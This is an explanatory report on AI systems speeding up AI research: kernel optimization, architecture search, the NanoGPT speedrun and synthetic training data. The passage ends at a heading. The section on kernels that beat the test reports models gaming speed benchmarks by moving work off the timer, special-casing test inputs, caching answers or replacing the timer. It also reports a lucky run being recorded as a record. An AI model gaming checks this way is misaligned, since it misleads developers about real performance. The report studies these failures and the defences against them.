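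The largest gains that an AI company has reported on its own production code come from OpenAI and apply to serving finished models. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that Codex studied weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among the computing cores of each chip. The old rules always split the work into a fixed number of pieces. With the new rules, models produce tokens (the word fragments they read and write) over 20% faster.

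Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten production kernels on its own. These rewrites and its other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model used for its own speculative decoding. It launched the training runs, monitored them and intervened when hardware failed. The new draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

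The table converts these gains into days with the same formula.

| Improvement | Reported gain | Days at tenfold growth | Days at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's scheduling formula | 0.7% of computing resources | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini training kernel | 1% less training time | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's load balancing | over 20% faster token generation | 29 | 61 |
| OpenAI's draft model | over 15% more efficient token generation | 22 | 46 |
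| OpenAI's production kernels | 20% lower serving cost | 35 | 74 |

If the three OpenAI gains multiplied fully, they would be worth nearly three months at tenfold growth, which is an upper estimate of their effect on the next model. Cheaper serving, like Jalapeño, helps training only indirectly.

OpenAI's engineers would also have improved the same code without the model. If they would have found a given saving six months later, AI brought it forward by six months, and the long-run benefit is smaller than the full 20%. OpenAI doesn't compare the model's savings with what its engineers would have found on their own. Still, it measured the cost of the whole serving system, which is much harder to improve by accident or by cheating than the speed of one kernel in a test.

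### From 3 times to 52 times

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports much larger speed-ups from a test it repeats with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, gives intermediate results of 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6.

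Anthropic warns against applying the 52-fold speed-up to its real training runs, because the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code could be improved. If those runs had become 52 times as fast, the gain would have equalled about 21 months of progress at tenfold growth a year.

A competent rewrite can make a program 50 times as fast by raising its use of a chip's speed from 1% to 50%, but a production kernel that already uses 50% can at most double in speed. Unless Mythos Preview found ways to do less arithmetic, its 52-fold gain means that the original code used less than 2% of what the hardware could do, which is too inefficient for any company to accept in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

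Another task in the same system card shows how quickly further speedups become harder to find. The model must speed up a kernel, and Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with forty, so the last thirty-two hours add only a factor of 1.5. Work on production code resembles those later hours. Mythos Preview sped the kernel up 399-fold at best. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard software around it, less than the older Opus 4.5, but 427-fold with experimental software. A score therefore reflects the tools as well as the model.

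The rise from 3 to 52 is still informative because the task stayed the same. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person does in a working day to far above it, on a task that, like kernel tuning, has a clear goal and an automatic check. But the test no longer provides much evidence of how close AI is to replacing researchers, and by June 2026 Anthropic had stopped relying on tasks like this one to assess whether its models could automate AI research.

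### Kernels that beat the test

When a test scores a model on how fast its program runs, the model can score well by exploiting the timing method instead of making the program faster. In some runs of the training-code test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the real work there, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded those runs from the results.

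KernelBench, a standard set of 250 kernel-writing problems, was open to similar tricks. GPT-5.5 was asked to write a kernel for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the test inputs contained no negative numbers, the right answer was always the input. The model's kernel checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed the correctness check with a 374-fold speed-up.

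Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, repaired the benchmark by adding hidden inputs, including negative, very small and larger numbers, and by making the speed comparison fairer. KernelBench compares each kernel with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, but it had left off a setting that sends matrix multiplications through faster, slightly less precise circuits. A model could therefore score very well just by using those circuits in its kernel, which PyTorch users can do with one line of code.

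With both repairs, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, meaning its kernels were slower on average than the code they were meant to replace. The fairer comparison accounted for most of the drop on problems with several operations in a row. About 28% of its correct kernels also needed more memory than PyTorch did.

These results understate what current systems can do. The models could not run their code, time it and try again, as AlphaEvolve and Codex do to get their gains. Also, GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch's on about half of the problems, and an engineer can keep PyTorch's version for the rest.

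However, agents that can run their code find more ways to cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Nvidia with 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. The benchmark's checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for gaming the test. Some programs computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it and returned a copy during the timed runs. Others did their work on a part of the chip's queue that the timer didn't cover, or replaced the timer.

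This is a problem for training as well as measurement, because a developer who rewards a model for fast kernels will also reward it for fake ones, and the model will learn to produce more of them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes two defences: an automatic analysis of the code and a second copy of GPT-5 that looks for known tricks. OpenAI has built a tool to check that the kernels GPT-5.6 Sol writes give correct results.

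A real improvement of 1% is easy to confuse with luck unless someone measures it carefully on a large scale. In one optimization task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments at the end, most of them with identical code, and recorded a lucky run as a new best. Anthropic gives the typical time as 7.58 microseconds and the "record" as 7.473, a difference of 1.4%.

### How much speed is left

A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows. If it has to carry out a certain number of operations and move a certain number of bytes, the shortest possible time is

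$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{arithmetic speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

Lin and colleagues calculated this limit for every problem in their benchmark and scored kernels by how close they came to it. The median score of their agents' kernels was 0.732, which means the typical kernel closed about 63% of the gap between a baseline and the limit. If the baseline took 100 microseconds and the limit was 50, the agents' version would take about 68 and could become at most 1.37 times as fast.

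A large speed-up over ordinary code is weak evidence that a kernel is near the chip's limit. In the same tests, some kernels were ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still more than ten times slower than the chip allowed. Unusual operations in new kinds of model can stay this far from the limit for a long time, because engineers concentrate on the kernels that use the most computing time. Speeding up those heavily used kernels would save the most computing time, but they have the least room for improvement.

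The limit on speed depends on both the calculation and the chip. A method that needs fewer operations, or less precise numbers, lowers the minimum running time. New chips also have features that old kernels don't use. Lin and colleagues argue that engineers working by hand cannot keep up indefinitely with new hardware and more complex models.

AI can therefore keep finding faster code for as long as people (or AI systems) design new chips and networks. Much of the gain, though, is speed that engineers would have reached later anyway. Suppose that programs on a new chip start at 70% of their eventual speed, and engineers close the gap steadily over six months. The average loss is 15%, so each chip loses about 27 days of work. If AI closed the gap in a week, it would recover nearly all of that time, but only once for each generation of chips.

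## Automated search for better architectures and training methods

A chip limits how fast its kernels can run, but a better network architecture or training method can still bring gains beyond that limit by reaching the same capability with fewer calculations. Researchers have tried to automate the search for such improvements for about a decade, first with fairly simple search programs and now with AI agents that work much more like human researchers.

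### How architecture search works

Neural architecture search needs a space of possible designs, a method for choosing which to try, and a way to score them without much computation. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that creates this space by dividing a working network into as many as 20 slots. Each slot holds one of up to eight interchangeable modules, which allows up to about 10<sup>18</sup> designs.

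Nobody can train that many networks, so a search method picks a few hundred. The system's default method is evolution, which keeps 16 designs, changes the modules in a good one, tests the result and drops an old design to make room. Even a few hundred full training runs would take too much compute, so each candidate gets only 30% of its planned training, for at most an hour on one chip. The best eight then get the full training. A short run is an imperfect proxy for full training, because a network that learns quickly at first may finish behind one that starts slowly.

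### What the early searches found

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google started modern architecture search with a paper presented in 2017. Their program used reinforcement learning to write descriptions of networks, trained each network on small images and favoured the choices that led to high accuracy. The result was about as good as the best human designs, but the search used 800 graphics chips for about four weeks. Later methods cut the computation roughly a thousandfold by letting all the candidates share one set of trained weights.

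In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared some of the leading methods with random search, which doesn't use the results of designs it has already tried. Random search did about as well. People had built the search spaces out of parts that already worked, so most combinations were decent and a clever search could do little better than a random one. Jeong and colleagues cite several studies that found the choice of space matters at least as much as the search algorithm.

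A fixed search space can also rule out the biggest discoveries. Zoph and Le's program had designed a new recurrent cell, the part of a network that carries information forward as it reads a text one word at a time. The new cell beat the standard one, the LSTM. A few months later, researchers mostly at Google published the Transformer, which no search over recurrent cells could have found because it has no recurrent cells.

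Searches that started from human breakthroughs found smaller but useful improvements. In 2019 Google ran an evolutionary search starting from the Transformer and found the Evolved Transformer, which matched a large Transformer's translation quality with about 38% fewer parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Most developers kept using the original. In 2023 Google searched over short programs for a better optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters, and found Lion. Lion needs less memory than the usual optimizer, Adam, because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on advertisements, but most developers of large language models stayed with versions of Adam.

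These early searches produced improvements but no feedback loop. An image classifier can't design networks, so finding a better one didn't help the next search. But if a language model runs the search, finding a better language model can improve the next search.

### ASI-Arch and its critics

A language-model agent can read papers, rewrite a network's code, train the network and decide what to try next. It can search through any design it can program. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known early example, ASI-Arch, which searches for linear attention architectures. A standard Transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length. Linear attention instead summarizes the earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation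 but can lose information.

Drawing on notes from about 100 papers, ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters and found 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by people. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, called 105 state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion. On average across 14 tests, the best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

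The first version of the paper called this an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat the world's best Go players. Sceptical readers suspected that many of the winning designs were just lucky, and the published numbers partly support this. If three-quarters of all attempts beat the baseline, the first test was not demanding. A third of each design's score in the search came from another language model's rating of it. At 1.3 billion parameters, the weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, so differences of half a point probably don't mean much.

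The comparison also gave each model the same amount of training text rather than the same compute. The five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text, which might have erased some or all of the finalists' lead.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of record designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and take this as a sign that more compute reliably brings more breakthroughs. But the number of designs above a fixed bar would grow linearly even if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success. To show that the search was making progress, the quality of the best designs has to keep rising. It did rise during the search, though on the small models.

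At least some of the designs' improvement seems to be real. When the system turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other kinds of linear attention, all three improved, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. The ideas were mostly familiar. A language model classified 49% of the components in the 105 winning designs as coming from the human literature, 45% as coming from the system's own experiments and under 7% as original.

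### A stricter test in 2026

A later search on the same problem had much better controls. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each instructed to work from a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change, two reviewers criticized it, and another agent programmed whatever survived. No design could be more than 20% slower per training step than the baseline, GDN2. Every model got the same training compute, so designs that needed more compute per token trained on less text.

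The winning design, CFDN, adds a second memory to GDN2's main one. The second memory holds context that applies to every query, and it learns from each error before the main memory does. In an earlier version, the main memory learned first, which improved text prediction but hurt reasoning and retrieval. An agent with a different scientific background saw those results and reversed the order. A similar search without the scientific backgrounds stopped improving after round 22 and reached about half the score, although Liu and colleagues ran each version only once.

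Most of CFDN's lead over GDN2 disappeared in further testing. CFDN led by 21 points on the quick retrieval test that guided the search, but by only 4 on the full retrieval test with models of the same size, 150 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it led by 0.4 points. Part of the drop must come from selection, because the top scorer among 63 candidates on a noisy test has usually benefited from luck as well as a good design.

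CFDN also predicted text better than GDN2, and that advantage shrank less at the larger size. At the small size, CFDN's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 0.03 lower than GDN2's on one set of texts and 0.045 lower on another. At the larger size, it was about 0.02 and 0.016 lower. GDN2 needed about 56 times as much compute to get from the small size to the large one. Based on how much GDN2's loss fell with that increase, CFDN's remaining lead is equivalent to about 4 to 11% more compute, or one to two and a half weeks of progress at tenfold growth a year. The true figure may be a little higher, since extra compute usually reduces loss less at larger sizes.

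Even this is uncertain. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons of architectures with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of the final test.

### The contest to train a small GPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is the longest public record of people and agents improving the same training code. Contestants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

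Little of this speedup required deep new ideas. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers and libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques another 3-fold, and new inventions another 1.6-fold. An agent that only knew the literature and carefully tested the techniques in it could therefore have made most of this progress.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and Jiang, 2025) gave agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but four is too few to conclude that agents' contributions are shallower than people's.

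The contest's third track fixes the model and data and scores entries by the number of training steps needed to reach a target, so contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings. The company Prime Intellect had Codex and Claude Code work on it for two weeks. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 runs. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, partly because Claude kept stopping for instructions. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

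Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* later tested how far 18 models could improve on a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps without internet access. People had by then reached 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human result, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. In the earlier experiment, Codex had reached 2,950 using GPT-5.5, which suggests that access to other people's latest work made a big difference, although Codex also had far more time and human help.

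The models mostly found the same ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The best ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also found pairs of changes that helped together but did harm individually. These skills should be useful in any research with noisy results, so they may matter more for the feedback argument than the 564 steps that Fable 5 saved.

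Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports results from another company's system on the original contest and on a similar one, in which a model trains for five minutes on a single chip. The table lists these results with the others.

| Result | Scale | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFDN, from Liu and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | GDN2, with equal compute | Worth about 4 to 11% more compute |
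| Recursive, NanoGPT speedrun | 124 million parameters | Previous record of 79.7 seconds | 3% less time |
| Recursive, five-minute training | Small model on one chip | Best result from a community of people and agents | About 1.3 times as fast to a set quality |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from Prime Intellect | 124 million parameters | Human record of 2,990 steps | 2% fewer steps |
| Claude Fable 5, from Prime Intellect | 124 million parameters | Tuned baseline of 3,290 steps | 17% fewer steps, but 5% more than the human record |

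Gains are larger when agents can tailor the training method and its low-level code together to a particular model and chip, as in *A-Train* (2026). On datasets the agents had not seen, the resulting programs reached their target loss 3.8 to 14 times as fast as separately tuned versions in PyTorch. They were 3.5 times as fast as a tuned version in torchtitan, a library made for large training runs. Leading AI companies already specialize their training code heavily, so they would probably gain less.

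### Do small improvements survive at large scale?

All these experiments are tiny by leading companies' standards. Training CFDN at its larger size took about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, while the largest training runs use more than 10<sup>26</sup>. METR (2026) warns in a July report that agents may solve "toy" training problems well yet be unable to improve the highly optimized algorithms used at the frontier.

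Some discoveries made in small experiments do work in large models. Muon, an optimizer that a person introduced in the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. But the history of AI suggests that the most valuable discoveries may be hard to recognize in small experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 at the scale of a large 2023 training run, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The move from LSTMs to the Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all the other changes they measured multiplied it by 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the new balance account for 88% of the total gain.

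At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, however, the whole decade of progress comes to only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from chips that Moore's law would give. The difference arises because a network's loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is training compute, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. A change that lowers only *a* saves the same share of compute at every size, while one that raises α saves a growing share as models grow. If the efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a method that is 8 times as efficient at 10<sup>16</sup> operations is 512 times as efficient at 10<sup>22</sup>.

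This can mislead automated search. Suppose a new architecture is 20% less efficient than the old one at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, but its relative efficiency rises by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations it would be nearly four times as efficient as the old one, but an agent that tested only small models would have rejected it.

Small improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested in small models and measured a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. The separate gains from an agent's successful experiments can therefore greatly overstate the improvement in a model that uses all of them.

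These estimates warrant caution. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across several factors of ten, so a small error in α would change the results a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, also found almost no sign that α had improved. But that study fitted curves to published models, which grew larger over the same years that methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. Training both kinds of network side by side is a more direct test, so the Transformer's advantage probably grew with scale, even if the factor of 352 is off.

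The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline architecture. A series of ever larger modern Transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it doesn't improve after an initial twofold gain. This complicates forecasting, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest uncertainty in whether a software feedback loop can sustain itself.

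Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because developers knew they would soon have much more compute and looked for methods that would benefit from it. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods. This is possible, and the speedrun shows that people can find plenty of improvements at a fixed size, but it doesn't show that they could have found anything as valuable as the Transformer that way.

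A discovery can also fail to carry over to other tasks. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes agents that learn over successive training runs how to adjust an optimizer. What they learned on three tasks initially helped on other machine-learning tasks, but this benefit peaked early, and further search increasingly fitted the original three. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues rewarded their agents only for predicting text, the winning design was better on one set of texts but worse at retrieval and common-sense questions than the design from the broader search.

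### Extrapolating from small runs

Developers can train models with each method at several small sizes, fit the curve above to the results, and compare the performance the curves predict at larger sizes. These curves, called scaling laws, can stay accurate across large increases in compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Chan and colleagues mention such extrapolations as a reason experiments might not have to grow along with the largest models, though they think the evidence is too limited to settle the question.

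Research on the balance between model size and training data shows how extrapolation can go wrong and how researchers can correct it. In 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws implied that most extra compute should go into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues attribute OpenAI's error partly to using models that were too small and leaving some of their parameters out of the count. DeepMind also derived its rule from smaller runs, training over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, but then confirmed it with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat one four times its size.

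Ranking two methods is harder than predicting the loss of one, because the difference between them is small. Suppose a new method is 10% more efficient than the old one in tests at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and the real training run will use 10<sup>26</sup>. If the estimated trend is wrong by 3% for each tenfold increase in operations, the error grows to 23% over the seven increases, which could make the new method less efficient than the old one.

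Testing at several sizes also takes more compute. If the largest test uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, and each smaller test uses a tenth of the one above, then each idea takes about 0.11% of the final run's compute. Testing nine hundred ideas would take as much compute as training the model itself, and agents can produce that many very quickly. Dropping the weak ones after the smallest test would cut the compute used for testing by about 99%, but it would also drop any idea that, like the hypothetical architecture above, outperforms only at larger sizes.

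## Models that produce their own training data

Even with a better architecture or training method, a model still needs data to learn from. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers use more of this text each year, and the supply is growing much more slowly than their use of it.

### When human text runs short

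*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimate that forecasters use most. It puts the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues still relied on this estimate in 2026 when they wrote that internet data will grow too slowly to support the current pace of progress beyond 2028.

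A rough calculation gives a similar date. Under DeepMind's rule, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so fivefold growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock. If training sets grew 2.2-fold a year from there, they would reach the full stock in 3.7 years, around the end of 2027. The web grows only roughly linearly, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

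The date depends on how companies train. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies often give them more text than the optimal ratio requires. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that exceeding the ratio by a factor of five would use up the stock of text by 2027. Companies could also enlarge their models without adding text, which could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute, or nearly three years of growth at the current rate, before the gains level off. A shortage of text would therefore slow pretraining gradually. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this has already happened, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace of progress.

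The size of the stock is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, a thirtieth of the larger estimate. Villalobos and colleagues published the same figure in 2022, but later raised it because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training data than collections of books and papers, and because models can train on the same text more than once. According to research cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but the benefit fades quickly after that.

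### Rewriting and distilling

The simplest way for a model to supply data is to rewrite what people have written. A developer gives it a web page and asks for the same content as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models to find out how much this helps. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks a model wrote from scratch were worse.

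At tenfold growth a year, a five- to tenfold gain would equal 8 to 12 months of progress. However, Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered web text, and the leading companies already filter theirs carefully, so they would gain less. Rewriting is also a weak feedback loop, because models with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't write better training text than models of that size. A company that switches to a much stronger rewriter may get no further benefit.

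A model can nevertheless predict some kinds of text better than the model that rewrote part of its training data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in their smallest training runs to 32% in their largest, which used 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The model from the largest run used a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. It predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources but was slightly worse on average.

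In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text. They trained a rewriter on it, then trained a new model of the same size on the original and rewritten text together. The new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Since the rewriter had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, the gain probably came from extracting more from them. Rewriting takes extra compute. Producing a token requires about four operations per parameter of the rewriter, while training on one requires six per parameter of the new model. If the models are the same size and a third of the training tokens are rewritten, rewriting adds about 22% to the compute needed for training.

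The largest gains in the first experiment were on mathematics and code, where rewritten text alone eventually worked best. The rewriting model had been trained on good collections of both, while the web text contained less of either, so the rewrites probably added knowledge that the web pages lacked.

Developers do this deliberately in distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to give an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama some of the reasoning ability of its own much larger model, R1. The news site Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute several times over by distilling leading models. Distillation helps them catch up, but it can't produce a model better than the best existing one unless the teacher's outputs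 are better than what that model normally produces.

### Practice with an automatic check

Giving a model more time can improve its work. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used this to improve without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program played out many continuations to find a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, although it used thousands of chips.

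Go has rules that settle who won. For language models, developers use tasks with a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the best-known public example. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward *r* from the check. Training then makes a solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

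$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 16 of 64 attempts are correct, those 16 have positive advantages and the other 48 have negative ones. People supply the problems and the checks, but the model writes all the reasoning it learns from. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned without solutions written by people. Its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

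Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 64 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI in 2026. They heard that developers want tasks the model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, and that developers may discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

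As a model improves, it therefore uses up its practice problems and needs harder ones. The supply of problems matters because reinforcement learning has become a main source of progress. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to companies using more compute for reinforcement learning.

### Tasks that models write

Harder practice usually requires an environment as well as a question. The environment determines what actions the model can take and what effects they have. It might be a copy of a software project, a spreadsheet program or a replica of a shopping site. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded.

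Models can now write some of these tasks themselves. Typically, one model proposes a task and a way to check it, and another tries to solve it. The tasks must be easier to check than to solve. For example, one model can insert a bug into a working program and use the program's existing tests to check whether the other has fixed it. According to tianpan.co's *How Agents Teach Themselves* (2026), a blog survey of such systems, one called SWE-RL did this and outperformed training on human data, with a gain of 10.4 points on a standard test of software repair.

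The table gives other results. The tool-use figures come from the same post. In EvoEnv, a model writes small programs that generate problems and check the answers, and the figures for it come from a paper summary by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026).

| Training | What the model produced | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, on AIME | Solutions | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Tool-using agents, average of four environments | Tasks and solutions | 12.0% | 23.5% |
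| The same agents, web browsing only | Tasks and solutions | 16.2% | 44.9% |
| EvoEnv, average score | Environments and solutions | 72.4 | 74.8 |

The big gains all came from models that started with low scores. EvoEnv started with a small model that already reasoned well and raised its score by only 2.4 points, though training the same model on fixed sets of public problems lowered its score. New problems seem to help when old ones no longer do, but these results are weak evidence about whether a leading model could keep improving this way for years.

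A proposer rewarded for producing tasks of suitable difficulty for the solver may also learn to game the reward by writing tasks with faulty checks. The interviewees in Barber and Denain's survey said resistance to this kind of gaming was the most important quality of an environment, even though models' behavior had improved over the previous year. They also complained about AI-written replicas of websites that had too many bugs to be useful.

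### Model collapse and the replies

All these methods train models on the output of models, which can make them worse. In a widely reported paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. The first generation had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 34 on real articles, and later generations were 20 to 28 points higher. Rare content disappeared first, and some later outputs were nonsense. Shumailov and colleagues called this effect model collapse.

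It can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose that each dataset contains *M* sentences and that a certain fact appears in one of them. The next model will mention the fact with probability 1/*M* in each sentence it writes, so the chance that it leaves the fact out altogether is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{M} \approx 37\%$$

No later generation can recover the fact after that. The chance that it has disappeared within five generations is about 73%.

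The calculation assumes that each generation of models is trained only on the previous generation's output. Developers have little reason to train that way, since they can keep the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of that text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it, using small models trained on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, loss kept rising. When they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, loss stayed level or fell. They also proved a similar result for simple linear models. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation *i* adds an amount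 proportional to 1/*i*<sup>2</sup>, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first amount. Making the synthetic dataset larger each time without keeping the real data slowed the growth in error but did not stop it.

Avoiding collapse does not mean that a model improves, however. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. To improve, a model needs some information that its own output lacks.

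An outside check can supply that information. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then repeatedly retrained it on its own images. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. When an outside verifier rejected poor images, the generator improved, and after 40 rounds its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

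Yi and colleagues also proved, for a linear model, that this process eventually converges on the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and can reverse. A proof checker or a good set of software tests is nearly unbiased, so a model can keep learning from it long after surpassing the people whose work it was trained on. A model trained on essay grades from another language model will tend to acquire the grader's biases and blind spots.

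The kind of synthetic data also mattered in later work on large training sets. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rewritten text in a single round of training, but when they mixed in invented textbooks, they saw the patterns predicted by the theory of model collapse.

### Slow and expensive checks

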